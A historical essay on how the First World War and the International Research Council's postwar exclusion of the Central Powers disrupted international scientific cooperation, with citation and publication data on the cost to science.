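Some scientists refused contact that no law or censor forbade. In 1917 the *Journal of Experimental Zoology* received a paper by Seiler, a Swiss researcher at an institute in Berlin. The reviewers thought highly of it, but the journal's American publisher refused to print work by enemy aliens and counted Seiler as one.

Loeb, one of the journal's editors, was appalled. He told a fellow editor that science "knows neither enemy nor friend". Yet seven months later he wrote that Germans had deliberately organised the sciences as part of a plan for world domination, and that Americans needed their own journals to escape German leadership. He came to see whole fields, such as the chemistry of colloids, as tainted by a German style of thinking. After the war he turned down a German author for his own new journal because he feared that others would boycott it, although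 he had condemned the publisher for doing the same. His views changed gradually, and he still helped individual Germans and sent journals to laboratories in central Europe.

German physicists had a similar dispute when Wien proposed that German physics journals suppress references to English papers. His colleague Friedrich Paschen refused. If Paschen had agreed, German readers would have lost track of British work even where they could still get hold of it.

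In Britain the chief target was Schuster, who had taught physics in Manchester for decades. He was attacked for being German, even though Göttingen expelled him for being British. The police confiscated the radio set on which he received weather and solar observations from the Continent. Newspapers campaigned against his election as president of the British Association, a large society for promoting science, and he took up the post in 1915 just as he learned that his son had been wounded fighting for Britain. The chemist Henry Armstrong sent the papers many letters about him. Senior colleagues such as the physicist Oliver Lodge defended Schuster, and he remained secretary of the Royal Society.

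### The end of the International Association of Academies

The International Association of Academies was due to hold its next assembly in Berlin in 1916, but once the war began, Allied academies would neither travel there nor take direction from a German academy. By 1914 its members had finished only one of the 31 projects it had adopted since its foundation, and that one only in part.

In 1914 Berlin proposed that the Dutch academy run the Association during the war and hand it back in time for the first assembly after the peace. The plan failed because the French refused. MacLeod reports that the British welcomed the idea, but Grau writes that France and England both turned it down and that Russia accepted. Both accounts could be right if the Royal Society liked the plan at first and then sided with the French, but neither historian says so.

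Berlin's condition made the plan harder to accept, because French academicians would have had to promise to work under German leadership again at a time when they were expelling Germans. Yet a transfer without conditions might have failed too, because the French were unwilling to share an association with German academies, whoever led it.

A year earlier, the Association had missed a better chance to base itself in a neutral country. Somsen's *Committing to internationalism* describes how Pieter Eijkman, a wealthy Dutch doctor, wanted to build a world capital of science in the dunes near The Hague. He argued that large powers could safely entrust their common institutions to a country with strong science and a weak military. The American steel magnate Andrew Carnegie declined to fund the project, but Eijkman prompted the Dutch academy to ask for the IAA's headquarters at the 1913 assembly.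 The request failed. If it had succeeded, the Association would have had a permanent office in the neutral Netherlands when the war began, and would not have needed French consent to move there.

No one formally dissolved the International Association of Academies (IAA). Its 1916 meeting did not take place, so Berlin could not hand over the leadership in the normal way. After the war, the German academies argued that the Association still existed, but the Allied academies set up a new organization instead.

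### How general relativity reached Cambridge

Einstein completed his general theory of relativity in Berlin in November 1915. It explained gravity as a curving of space and time around heavy bodies. It accounted for a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. It also predicted that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by 1.75 seconds of arc (about a two-thousandth of a degree), twice the figure calculated from Newton's theory.

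Einstein predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight. Astronomers could test this only during a total eclipse, when the Moon covers the Sun and the stars that appear near it become visible. They would photograph those stars and compare their positions with photographs taken when the Sun was elsewhere. A German team under Erwin Freundlich went to Russia to do this during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out first and the Russians interned them. This was lucky for Einstein, because he was still predicting only half the correct amount of bending.

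British physicists knew almost nothing about Einstein's finished theory of general relativity, but physicists in neutral Leiden knew a great deal. Lorentz had criticised and corrected Einstein's work by letter throughout, Ehrenfest was a close friend, and Einstein visited them in the autumn of 1916. Willem de Sitter, a Leiden astronomer, learned the theory from them and saw that astronomers would have to test it.

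In 1916 de Sitter wrote about the theory to Arthur Eddington, a Cambridge astronomer and secretary of the Royal Astronomical Society. Eddington replied that he had heard only vague rumours of it and doubted that anyone in England knew the details. He encouraged de Sitter to write for the Society's journal, the *Monthly Notices*, which published three long papers by him in 1916 and 1917. In them de Sitter explained the theory in English for readers new to its mathematics and worked out what it implied for the Moon, the planets and the universe as a whole.

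De Sitter was lucky to have Eddington as his correspondent, since Eddington was one of the few British astronomers able to master the mathematics of general relativity. He was also a Quaker who opposed the war and had no wish to boycott German science. He became the theory's leading advocate in English and published a full account of it in 1918.

Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, was more sceptical about the theory but thought it deserved a test. In March 1917 he pointed out that the eclipse of 29 May 1919 would be exceptionally good for testing it, because the Sun would be in front of the Hyades, a bright star cluster. British astronomers began planning two expeditions during the war. In 1918 the authorities tried to conscript Eddington, who declared himself a conscientious objector. Dyson wrote in his support, and a tribunal exempted him on the understanding that he would continue his work on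 the eclipse.

Eddington went to the island of Príncipe, off West Africa, and a second team went to Sobral in Brazil. Cloud spoiled most of Eddington's photographs, and the few usable ones gave a deflection of 1.61 seconds of arc. At Sobral, a small telescope gave 1.98 and a larger one gave 0.93, which is close to the Newtonian value. The astronomers set the 0.93 result aside because the Sun's heat had apparently spoiled the larger telescope's focus. Critics have accused them of choosing the answer they wanted. Greenwich astronomers remeasured the rejected plates with modern equipment in 1979 and got about 1.55, which supports the decision to set the original result aside.

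The news travelled back by the same route. Lorentz heard of the preliminary results and telegraphed them to Einstein in September 1919. Dyson and Eddington announced the final figures in London on 6 November, at a joint meeting of the Royal Society and the Royal Astronomical Society, and Einstein became world-famous within days.

Without de Sitter, the theory would still have reached Britain after the armistice. But the 1919 eclipse came only six months later, too soon for astronomers to learn a difficult new theory, raise money and ship telescopes to the tropics. They would probably have had to wait for the eclipse of 1922, which American astronomers used to confirm the result. The Dutch channel therefore saved about three years on one of the most important tests in physics. It also allowed British scientists to confirm a theory from Berlin while their academies were excluding Germany.

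### Telegrams, metres and fish

Three organised services also lasted through the war. The first replaced the telegraph office at Kiel. Pickering and Dyson tried to run a substitute between Harvard and Greenwich, with Dyson forwarding each American message separately to Allied and neutral observatories in Europe. At the same time Elis Strömgren, the leading astronomer in Denmark, offered to run the whole service from Copenhagen. Astronomers in Germany and Austria trusted him, and he promised both sides to keep it going throughout the war.

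The British government saw the astronomers' telegrams only as coded messages going to the enemy. The Post Office refused to allow them, even after Dyson supplied the key to the code, but many got through because postal officials had little experience of censorship. When the War Office took over, it was stricter and demanded a decoded version of each telegram. An astronomer at Liverpool explained his messages to his observatory's directors, who still told him to stop. The service survived despite the British authorities, and Copenhagen later became the official telegram office of the International Astronomical Union, a role it kept until 1965.

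The International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which kept the standard metre and kilogram outside Paris, operated under a treaty, the Metre Convention. A committee of scientists from the member countries supervised it. Foerster, whose name had appeared on both manifestos of 1914, was the committee's president from 1891 to 1920, so a German headed a body on French soil throughout the war. The committee could not meet, but the laboratory stayed open, and a Swiss physicist, Charles Édouard Guillaume, was its director from 1915. The Treaty of Versailles kept the Convention in force, so Germany remained a member.

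Britain, Germany, Russia and five other northern countries founded the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea in 1902 to study fish stocks and the seas they lived in. Warships and mines ended joint research in the North Sea, but the Council, which had its office in Copenhagen, carried on under the same Danish secretary, Captain C. F. Drechsel. Otto Pettersson, a Swede, replaced its German president in 1915, and an Englishman replaced Pettersson in 1920.

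### What did the survivors have in common?

Having a neutral host seems to have helped contacts continue, since three of the four cases were hosted in Leiden or Copenhagen. The metre laboratory had no neutral host, but it helped that its director was Swiss. The host country also had to remain neutral. In 1913 the industrialist Ernest Solvay gave money to the International Association of Chemical Societies on condition that it put its permanent office in Brussels. Belgium was neutral then, but the German army occupied the city a year later.

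The same association is evidence that narrow technical work was not safe from the war. Fourteen chemical societies had joined it to agree on non-political matters such as the names of compounds and the values of atomic weights. It stopped functioning when the war began, and its members dissolved it in 1919. Two of the three chemists who had met to set it up, Ostwald and Ramsay, were on opposite sides of the quarrel over the manifesto by October 1914.

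Treaties protected international work on the metre but not the International Geodetic Association, which also rested on an agreement between governments. That agreement ran only until the end of 1916, the association's central office was in Potsdam, near Berlin, and governments at war with each other would not renew it together. Dutch and Swiss scientists then organised a smaller association of neutral countries, which supported a long-running study of the wobble in the Earth's axis until the peace. The fisheries council had no treaty, because its members had founded it by exchanging letters.

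Personal trust mattered a great deal to the contacts through Leiden and Copenhagen. Einstein is unlikely to have explained his unfinished ideas to a stranger, and astronomers on both sides relied on Strömgren's word. But Einstein also trusted Levi-Civita, and the post between Berlin and Italy still stopped.

A better explanation is that the contacts that continued did not need any new agreement between enemies. The metre treaty had no expiry date, and the fisheries council already had its office in Copenhagen. Strömgren and de Sitter could start work without asking an academy to vote. The IAA needed French consent to move to the Netherlands, and the geodesists needed a new convention, but neither was possible at the time. The chemists' association fits less well, because it stopped despite having rules, members and money, though the occupation of Brussels may account for that. With so few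 cases, this is only a likely explanation.

The contacts that survived differed in how much science they carried. The metre committee and the fisheries council kept Germans and Allies in the same organisation on paper, which made it easier to start again, but little new science passed through them during the war. De Sitter's letters conveyed a great deal, but no institution supported them. If he had fallen ill in 1916, or if Eddington had shared Ramsay's opinion of Germans, nobody else would have been in place to do the same job.

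## How did the International Research Council exclude the defeated countries?

The Allied academies began planning for peace during the war. Late in 1916 Gaston Darboux, a permanent secretary of the French Academy of Sciences, wrote to Arthur Schuster at the Royal Society to suggest a meeting on organising international science after the war. Darboux died a few weeks later, and in July 1917 his successor, Émile Picard, took up the idea again with Schuster and with George Ellery Hale in Washington. Two years later their project had become the International Research Council (IRC), whose rules kept scientists from the Central Powers out of most organised international science.

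### What the organisers wanted

On 30 September 1918, Picard's academy resolved that the Allies should shut the enemy states out of all international scientific associations and draw up new conventions for bodies to replace those associations. Fox, in *The International Research Council and Its Unions, 1919-1931*, finds that the French, represented by Picard, were especially influential in these early discussions.

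Hale cared more about how international science would be organised. He wanted every country to set up a research council, controlled by its national academy, like the one he had helped to found in Washington, and he wanted an international organisation to join these councils together. This plan did not depend on excluding the defeated countries, but Hale accepted their exclusion and took a seat on the new body's executive.

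Schuster wanted the leading academies to agree among themselves before calling a larger meeting, so in August 1917 he proposed a preliminary conference. The Americans could not travel in wartime, and the French and British met alone in London that December. Schuster's view of excluding the Germans is less clear. He was German-born and had suffered for it during the war, yet he became the IRC's general secretary and ran it under rules that excluded them.

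The private talks between Paris and London offended the Italians. In January 1918 the British ambassador in Rome reported that a member of the Accademia dei Lincei, Italy's leading academy, had learned of the plan and wanted to know why nobody had told Italy. According to Fauque, the organisers had to invite the other Allies too. The mathematician Vito Volterra became Italy's member of the executive. His position on Germany was probably closest to Picard's, since *Opposition to the Boycott of German Mathematics in the Early 1920s* (Siegmund-Schultze, 2011) lists him among the mathematicians who tended to resist reconciliation.

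None of the four blocked the exclusion of Germany. The clearest difference was between the French and the Americans, over the neutral countries. American astronomers, Hale among them, formally approved admitting neutral countries to their new union promptly after peace was concluded. The French chemist Albin Haller proposed only that "approved" neutral nations might join in due course.

### London, Paris and Brussels

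On 9 October 1918, a month before the armistice, 33 delegates from eight Allied countries met in London, where they considered the French resolutions and Hale's proposals. Fauque finds that their decisions drew heavily on the French text, and some also on Hale's plan for an organisation of research councils.

Shaw (1923), in *The Meteorological Section of the International Geodetic and Geophysical Union*, prints the main resolution in French. Under it, the nations at war with the Central Powers would withdraw from the existing international associations as soon as circumstances allowed, following each association's own rules, and would immediately start founding new ones, possibly with the help of neutral countries. The Allies could therefore leave the old bodies lawfully and build new ones to which Germany had never belonged, without having to expel it from anything.

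The delegates publicly justified the exclusion on moral grounds. *Scientists' Repudiation* (1918), a cable report printed in New Zealand's Northern Advocate, reported that they would not renew personal relations with enemy scientists until the enemy renounced its "atrocious policy of murders and outrages". On that wording, German scientists could restore relations by renouncing what their army had done. The rules the Allies adopted the next summer instead excluded scientists by country, for a fixed number of years.

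The second conference met in Paris from 26 to 29 November, two weeks after the fighting stopped, with 46 delegates from ten countries. *Académie des sciences (France)*, an entry in the archive catalogue SNAC, lists Picard, Schuster, Hale and Volterra among those present. Frank Dyson also attended, while preparing the eclipse expeditions that would test Einstein's theory. The delegates founded the IRC, chose Brussels as its legal seat and elected an executive made up of the four organisers and the Belgian astronomer Georges Lecointe, with Picard as president. They also debated draft statutes from the committee for astronomy, article by article. They used the draft as the basis of the IRC's own statutes and as a model for the unions, the international bodies for single disciplines that the IRC would create.

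The third conference, in Brussels, adopted the IRC's statutes on 28 July 1919, a month after Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles. *International Union of Academies and the American Council of Learned Societies*, a contemporary American account, describes the IRC as a union of the research councils that the belligerents had created to mobilise science for war. According to the account, it was "no longer an engine of war" once it opened to neutral academies. But the founders of this peacetime organisation had still started with the members of a military alliance. Scholars in the humanities formed a similar body, also on the initiative of French academies.

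### How the rules worked

The IRC had 25 statutes, by Shaw's count. The first gave it the task of promoting new international unions "in accordance with Article 1 of the resolution of London", so the founders wrote the wartime decision into its purpose. A country could join through its academy, its research council, a similar institution or its government. Hale therefore got his international body, but no country had to copy his model of a national research council.

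Countries that had not fought the Central Powers needed an invitation from the general assembly. The notes to the International Research Council's *Statuts* (1928) record that the assembly voted unanimously on 28 July 1919 to invite 13 more countries, including the Netherlands, Switzerland, Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Spain. The list also included Czechoslovakia, whose territory had belonged to Austria-Hungary until the previous autumn. The council's rules therefore excluded a chemist in Vienna who had opposed the war but not one in Prague who had spent it working for the Austrian army.

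The unions had to follow the same rule. Each needed the IRC to approve its statutes, and the astronomers' statutes left the admission of countries to the IRC's regulations. The astronomers could not have admitted Germany on their own authority, even if they had all wanted to.

The bar covered individuals as well as academies. Under the statutes printed in Campbell and Stebbins's *Report on the Organization of the International Astronomical Union* (1920), the union's president could invite as guests, and its committees could add as members, only scientists who were subjects of a member country. Fox notes that the ban extended even to the use of the German language. The historian Brigitte Schroeder-Gudehus gives the fullest list of restrictions in *Vorausgeschickt* ("A word in advance"): the unions had to bar scientists from the Central Powers from becoming members, giving guest lectures, attending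 international congresses, publishing in or exchanging journals, and working in the central bureaux.

The voting rules made the exclusion hard to remove. Delegates settled scientific questions by a simple majority, with one vote each. On all other questions, each country's number of votes depended on its population. Campbell and Stebbins say the astronomers used the same scale as the IRC, and the International Astronomical Union's *Statutes of Convention* gives the population bands. The examples here use approximate 1920 populations.

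| Population | Votes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 million | 1 | Switzerland, Denmark, Norway |
| 5 to 10 million | 2 | Sweden; Belgium without the Congo |
| 10 to 15 million | 3 | The new Yugoslav kingdom, which included Serbia |
| 15 to 20 million | 4 | Romania |
| Over 20 million | 5 | France, Britain, Italy, Japan, the United States, Brazil, Poland, Spain; the Netherlands with its colonies |

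The astronomers needed two-thirds of the votes of all member countries to change their statutes. The IRC's threshold was almost certainly the same, since both sets of statutes came from one draft. A country that neither attended nor sent in its vote therefore counted against a change.

If the ten countries represented in Paris and the six European neutrals had all joined, there would have been 59 votes, and a change would have needed 40. The ten would have had 44 votes: 35 for the seven largest Allied countries, four for Romania, three for Yugoslavia and two for Belgium. The neutrals would have had 15: five each for Spain and the Netherlands, two for Sweden, and one each for Switzerland, Denmark and Norway. The neutrals would have been 25 votes short by themselves, and five short even if Britain, the United States, Italy and Japan had all joined them.

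Britain and France gained no votes from the rule that a country could count its colonies, because their home populations already gave them the maximum of five. The rule mattered more to smaller colonial powers, and it raised the Netherlands from two votes to five. Britain did gain from a different rule, which gave Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa their own votes. Including theirs, Britain could count on up to 12 votes, as many as the six Neutrals would have had without the Dutch colonies.

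The statutes were to run for twelve years from 1 January 1920. At the end of 1931 the members could review them and agree to continue them for another twelve. Unless two-thirds of the votes supported ending the exclusion sooner, German scientists could expect to wait until 1932, with no promise of admission even then. The members repealed the bar in June 1926, after years of argument and under political pressure.

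### Why the Neutrals joined

Dutch scientists had close ties with colleagues in Germany and Austria and were uneasy about excluding them, but the Netherlands still joined the IRC and several of its unions. According to Schroeder-Gudehus, the founding academies also quickly brought in the other neutral academies.

One reason neutral countries joined the International Research Council (IRC) was that it left them no alternative. Schroeder-Gudehus explains that the IRC hurried to cover every natural science so that no rival organisation could start up. In Brussels the Allies accepted an American recommendation that their new astronomical union take over the study of the Earth's wobbling axis, work that an association of neutral countries had supported during the war. Neutral astronomers who wanted a say in the work now had to join the union, which required their countries to join the IRC.

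Membership also brought practical benefits. The old International Association of Academies had no income, whereas the new unions collected an annual contribution from every member country. Shaw, the first president of the meteorologists' section, called this money the new feature of the organisation. His section began with about 32,500 francs and expected 22,400 more each year. At its 1922 meeting in Rome, it set aside 15,000 francs to send up instruments by balloon over seas and deserts where nobody had measured the upper air. Axel Wallén of Sweden sat on the committee that would spend the money, and the next meeting was due to be in Madrid.

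The founders also wanted the Neutrals to join. The astronomers left one of their five vice-presidencies empty until neutral countries joined. An organisation of Allies alone would hardly have been international, so the Neutrals' best chance to bargain was probably before they joined. Once they were members, they had to win a vote under rules weighted against them.

Some scientists hoped to change the organisation from inside. Fox writes that the Utrecht chemist Ernst Cohen served the chemical union loyally while working to relax the ban, especially as the union's president from 1925. This was a reasonable plan, but each neutral academy that joined made the IRC look more like the legitimate government of world science, which made its existing form easier to defend.

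### The first unions

The astronomers were the best prepared. Thirty-three of them, from five Allied countries, met in Brussels and divided the field among 32 committees, each with a definite job such as eclipses or double stars. The first committee on the list, chaired by Arthur Eddington, was on relativity. Its nine members included Levi-Civita and Picard. Einstein was not a member, although the committee existed to study his theory. De Sitter, who had explained the theory to the British, was not a member either, because the Netherlands had not yet joined.

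Chemists had a harder time because two French groups had different plans. Haller was president of the International Association of Chemical Societies, which had stopped working when the war began, and he wanted to revive it without the Central Powers. Younger chemists with links to industry, led by Charles Moureu, wanted a broader organisation that would also deal with patents and industrial standards. In April 1919 they held a conference in Paris and drafted statutes for it. Of the 43 chemists present, 21 were French, and the new body was to have its headquarters in the building of the French society for industrial chemistry. Fauque finds it hard to avoid the impression that this was a French coup.

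Haller meanwhile wrote to all 14 societies in the old association, asking them to dissolve it, accept a successor without the Central Powers and return its funds to the industrialist Ernest Solvay. They included the German Chemical Society, a founding member, so he was asking it to approve its own exclusion. Eleven societies replied and seven agreed, a majority of the replies but only half of the members. Solvay had been willing to pay for a successor headquartered in Brussels, but the chemists chose Paris and never received his money.

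The statutes of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry went through seven versions. Schuster asked for the last change, which removed a list of five founding countries, because the list left out Japan. On 28 July 1919 the assembly in Brussels unanimously approved the new unions without a public reading of their statutes. Fauque counts three unions, for astronomy, chemistry, and geodesy and geophysics, while Fox counts four, perhaps because he includes the radio science union, which followed soon afterwards.

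The mathematicians founded their union at a congress in Strasbourg in September 1920. The city had been under German rule until 1918 and was now French again, so meeting there made a political point. They elected a Belgian, Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin, as the first president. The union never did much. Siegmund-Schultze cites its historian, Olli Lehto, who found a "lack of mathematical substance" in its work.

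Physicists moved even more slowly, and most of them seem to have seen little point in a union without Germans. They approved statutes in Paris in December 1923 and made William Henry Bragg president, who had written kindly to Wilhelm Wien in the first winter of the war. According to Navarro, in *International scientific institutions between war and peace*, they also agreed informally to keep the union more or less dormant until German physicists could join. The agreement complied with the rule excluding Germans, though not in the way its authors had intended.

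### The case for exclusion

Supporters of the bar gave several reasons, which together make an argument like this:

1. The German army committed crimes in Belgium.
2. Germany's leading scientists publicly denied those crimes and had not withdrawn their denials.
3. German scientists had put their knowledge at the army's disposal, above all by making poison gas.
4. If they returned to international bodies, they would soon dominate them again.
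5. Only exclusion would teach them to behave honestly and respectfully towards colleagues abroad.
6. Allied scientists should therefore keep the Central Powers out for years after the peace.

The first premise is true, and the second was nearly true in July 1919. Planck had qualified the Manifesto of the Ninety-Three in 1916 without withdrawing its denials, and Hans Wehberg did not publish his survey of the signatories until 1920. These two premises are the strongest part of the case. A Belgian professor whose neighbours had been shot, and whose German colleagues had signed a statement denying it, had good reason not to want to sit beside those colleagues at dinner. Fauque writes that for several years after the war Allied scientists found such contact inconceivable. But this feeling is a better argument for a pause that each person could end when ready than for a rule that also bound the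 Dutch and the Swedes.

War work is a weaker reason for the exclusion. Germany used chlorine first, which gives the argument some weight, but the French, British and Americans had all put their own chemists to work on gas, and several of the IRC's founders had organised military research. A rule against scientists who had made weapons would have excluded most of the delegates in Brussels too.

The fear of German leadership was sincere and had some basis. Before the war, German scientists had won more Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry than scientists from any other country, and they ran central bureaux and journals that colleagues abroad relied on. The American mathematician Edwin Bidwell Wilson wrote in 1916 that German scholarship was fashionable in his country because "it stimulates mediocrity", and in 1918 he published "Insidious Scientific Control" in *Science*. The chemists who met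 in Paris in April 1919 hoped to create a bibliographical journal so that they would not have to depend on German ones.

Unlike the others, this fourth premise has nothing to do with guilt. German chemists would have been equally strong competitors if their army had never entered Belgium. The premise also does not require excluding them, since the Allies could have founded better journals and still let Germans read and write for them.

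The fifth premise is a prediction about the effect of exclusion. Schroeder-Gudehus reports that the Allied academies held that only exclusion could restore the ethical backbone of German science. Humiliating a profession is more likely to cause resentment, and German academics responded with a counter-boycott. They also came to see their scientific reputation as the only kind of power their country still had after losing the war.

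### The objections

The main objection at the time was that the bar punished people for their nationality. It applied equally to Fritz Haber, who had directed the gas attack at Ypres, and Georg Friedrich Nicolai, who had lost his army rank after opposing the manifesto. It covered Austrians, Hungarians and Bulgarians as well as Germans. Because it was to last until 1931, it also covered people who had been children when the manifesto appeared, such as Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, who was twelve at the time.

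Supporters of the exclusion could point out that nearly every university teacher in Germany had signed the declaration of 16 October 1914, which said that the army and the people shared a single spirit. This gave them some grounds for holding German academics responsible as a profession. But it didn't justify excluding academics from the other defeated countries, or Germans who had refused to sign or had been too young to.

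The English mathematician G. H. Hardy opposed exclusion without disputing any of the premises behind it. He thought a congress that sorted mathematicians by country was wrong in itself, however guilty the Germans were. In September 1921 he wrote from a mathematicians' meeting in Jena, Germany, to the Swede Gösta Mittag-Leffler, who was trying to bring both sides together in the journal he edited. Hardy said he was "in no circumstances prepared to take part" in a congress that shut out particular countries, whether "for good reasons or for bad".

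German critics weakened a good case by overstating it. Edmund Landau, a number theorist at Göttingen, told Mittag-Leffler in March 1922 that Germans had never rejected individual scholars from enemy countries since 1914. Siegmund-Schultze considers the claim too broad. The Göttingen academy, for example, had expelled Schuster during the war.

Other critics thought the rule was bad for science. The physicist Niels Bohr and his brother Harald, a mathematician, told an official of the Rockefeller Foundation in 1925 that the Germans mattered as much to them scientifically as any nation. Wilson, despite his contempt for German scholarship, came to a similar view, and wrote to Picard in December 1924 that the IRC was "possibly, though not surely, a bad thing" for future cooperation. Wilson's letter is better evidence than Hardy's of how far opinion had moved, because Hardy was a friend of Landau's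 and had opposed the boycott for years.

### Was the manifesto the cause?

The rules of 1919 barred David Hilbert from congresses of the new mathematical union, although he had not signed the manifesto. If Allied scientists had excluded Germany because of the manifesto, they would most naturally have barred only the people who signed it and let them back when they withdrew their names. The French Academy of Sciences had done roughly the first of these in 1915, when it removed four signatories and kept Hilbert.

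The timing also fits badly with German guilt as the motive. Darboux wrote to Schuster more than two years after the manifesto appeared, when both men had to think about who would run international science after the war. Some decisions in Brussels had nothing to do with German guilt. Elis Strömgren's telegram service in neutral Copenhagen had worked for astronomers on both sides throughout the war, but the Allies put their central telegram bureau at the Belgian royal observatory, whose director, Lecointe, sat on the IRC's executive. They put the international time bureau in Paris. Strömgren posed no threat, so the Allies most likely wanted these offices for themselves.

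However, Fauque counts the manifesto among the causes, along with Germany's conduct in Belgium and its use of poison gas. The delegates in London spoke of murders and outrages, and there is no reason to doubt their sincerity. Anger at the war would probably have kept the two sides apart for a few years even if nobody had written to the newspapers in October 1914.

The manifesto seems to have mattered most as proof. Schroeder-Gudehus calls it a handy exhibit, and a neutral academy could not easily dismiss it, because the signatures were genuine and its denials were false. It connected the army's crimes to particular professors more simply than the invasion or the use of gas could. Without it, the men who wanted to end Germany's lead in science would have found it harder to present this as a moral duty. They could have kept the Germans out of Allied bodies for a while, but they might well have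 failed to persuade the Dutch and the Scandinavians to join them.

According to Wehberg's survey, half of the surviving signatories had said by 1920 that they regretted the manifesto. This partly met the London conference's demand, but when the Neutrals proposed admitting the Central Powers in 1922, the Allied majority still voted to keep them out.

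## What did the break cost science?

Scientists who had relied on the enemy camp's best research published far less after 1914 than colleagues who had relied on research from home. In probably the most detailed attempt to measure the damage, Iaria and colleagues estimate that the difference was about a third for American biochemists. But the loss began during the war, before the International Research Council existed. Quantum mechanics, the greatest advance in physics in the 1920s, came largely from Germany, which the council was keeping out.

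### Journals and congresses

Before the war, the *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie* reached Harvard in about 26 days. In 1917 it took about 500. The delay was still close to 150 days in 1919 and about 100 days between 1921 and 1923, and it took until 1927 to return almost to its pre-war length. Delays to the *Annalen der Physik*, which had published Einstein's 1905 papers, followed much the same pattern.

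Journals from friendly countries also arrived late, but only by weeks. The French *Comptes Rendus* took about 45 days to arrive in 1917 and 57 in 1919, up from 21, and returned to normal after 1921. *Nature* took 27 days during the war, up from 10, and 19 days by 1921. To test whether German publishers were running late, Iaria and colleagues also checked the date stamps on the *Annalen der Physik* at the University of Heidelberg. The delay grew there too, but far less than at Harvard, so most of the hold-up happened between Germany and America.

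International congresses almost stopped during the war, with only seven large ones held between 1915 and 1918, compared with 443 between 1900 and 1914. The number rose from fewer than 20 in 1919 to 110 in 1926 and 165 in 1930. According to figures Kerkhof published in 1940, the ban on Germans covered every international congress in 1919, about 85% in 1920, about 60% in 1921 and 1922, about half in 1924 and 1925, and fewer than 15% after 1926. *International Knowledge Flows* (Iaria and Waldinger, 2015), an earlier working paper from the same project, also gives about 60% for 1923.

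By the mid-1920s, a German scientist could attend about half of all international congresses. But those still closed to Germans included some of the most important, such as the International Congress of Mathematicians. It was the largest meeting in its field, and Germans had made up more than half of the attendees at its 1904 meeting in Heidelberg.

| Congress of mathematicians | German delegates | All delegates |
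|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg, 1904 | 204 | 396 |
| Rome, 1908 | 174 | 700 |
| Cambridge, 1912 | 70 | 709 |
| Strasbourg, 1920 | 0 | 257 |
| Toronto, 1924 | 0 | 626 |
| Bologna, 1928 | 106 | 1,116 |
| Zürich, 1932 | 142 | 853 |

Nine of the 31 participants at the 1913 Solvay Conference in physics came from the Central Powers, but none did at the 1921 or 1924 conferences. Einstein was the only German the organisers invited to those two. He declined in 1921 for personal reasons and in 1924 because they had invited none of his German colleagues. In 1927 five of the 30 participants came from the Central Powers, or seven counting Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger, who took up professorships in Germany that year.

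### What scientists stopped citing

Papers that cite very influential recent research are more likely to become influential themselves. This could simply be because the best scientists mostly cite one another, as the three economists point out in their VoxEU summary, *The importance of frontier knowledge for the generation of ideas*. The war offered a way to separate the effect of access to research from the effect of ability, because it cut thousands of scientists off from foreign research for reasons unrelated to their ability.

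The economists combined four sets of records: articles from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930, with their references; the censuses of university teachers from 1900 and 1914; nominations for the science Nobel Prizes from 1905 to 1945; and the full text of more than 2.5 million American patents. They studied medicine, biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics, which together had 15,891 university scientists in 1914. Most journals did not print where an author worked, so when an address was missing, the economists looked up the author in the censuses to find his country.

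They then took 35,126 papers and sorted their references to research from the previous five years into three groups: the author's own country, friendly foreign countries and the enemy camp. After 1914, the gap between the share of references to home research and the share to enemy research widened by 22 percentage points. The gap between home and friendly foreign countries widened by only seven points.

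Iaria and colleagues call the first change a decline of about 85%, but this figure describes the gap between home and enemy citations, which widens both when scientists cite the enemy less and when they cite their own country more. The same calculation for the most influential 1% of research gives a decline of 131%, although a share cannot fall by more than 100%. Because the three shares add up to about 100%, the enemy share can be calculated separately. It fell by roughly half, from about 26% of recent references before the war to an average of about 14% from 1915 to 1930, with a low of about 7% around the end of the war.

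The two camps also began to work on different topics. The economists measured this with latent semantic analysis, which uses patterns in which words appear together in titles. It can identify a paper on a "manifold" and one on "topology" as probably related, even if their titles share no words. For each paper, they found the most similar recent title from home, from friendly countries and from the enemy camp. After 1914, similarity to enemy titles fell by almost half a standard deviation relative to home titles, a moderate change given how much papers normally vary. Similarity to friendly countries' titles did not change significantly. Leaving out chemistry hardly altered the result, so research on poison gas does not explain it.

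Two communities that follow separate ideas might discover more between them than one community that follows a single fashion, so working on different problems is not necessarily a loss. To find out whether science suffered, the economists had to measure what scientists produced.

### Ignorance or refusal?

A chemist in Paris might have read a German paper and deliberately not cited it. Wilhelm Wien wanted German physicists to do the same with English work.

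To test whether scientists were refusing to cite enemy research, Iaria and colleagues looked at citations to enemy papers from before the war, which both sides had been able to read. A scientist who refused to cite Germans should have dropped their papers from 1912 as well as those from 1917. But citations to pre-war enemy research did not fall during the war or the boycott. They also repeated their main test without chemists, whose weapons work had caused the most resentment, and the results barely changed. They conclude that most scientists failed to cite recent enemy research because they did not know about it.

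That is probably right, though a scientist could more easily leave out a minor new paper than a pre-war classic on which his field depended. The test also can't distinguish scientists who couldn't get German journals from those who no longer wanted to read them. Jacques Loeb, who increasingly distrusted German science, might have ignored a new German paper even if it had been on his desk.

### Fewer papers and fewer breakthroughs

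Almost every scientist lost something during the war, so the economists compared those who had relied heavily on enemy research with those who had not. They defined frontier research as the 1% of papers most cited up to the present, so what qualifies depends on what later scientists chose to cite. They used references in papers published before 1914 to calculate how much each field in each country had relied on frontier research from each of the three groups. They then compared output before and after 1914 for 8,734 scientists who had university posts by that year.

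Germany led the world in biochemistry, whereas much of the best biology came from the United States and Britain. The break therefore cut American biochemists off from more of the leading research in their field than it did American biologists.

| Source of the frontier research they cited before the war | American biochemists | American biologists |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy camp, mainly Germany | 32% | 6% |
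| Friendly countries, mainly Britain | 12% | 27% |
| United States | 56% | 67% |

The estimates imply that after 1914 a biochemist published 0.15 fewer papers a year, or about one fewer every seven years, than he would have if his field had changed as biology did. That is a 33% reduction from a normal rate of just under half a paper a year in these journals. If the war had simply distracted everyone, the two groups should have lost about the same amount. The economists derive this figure from the pattern across all fields and countries, not from a direct count of American biochemists' papers. They estimate an even larger loss for Italian physicists, who had depended on foreign research more than almost anyone. Compared with a field that cited only its own country's frontier research, they published 55% fewer papers.

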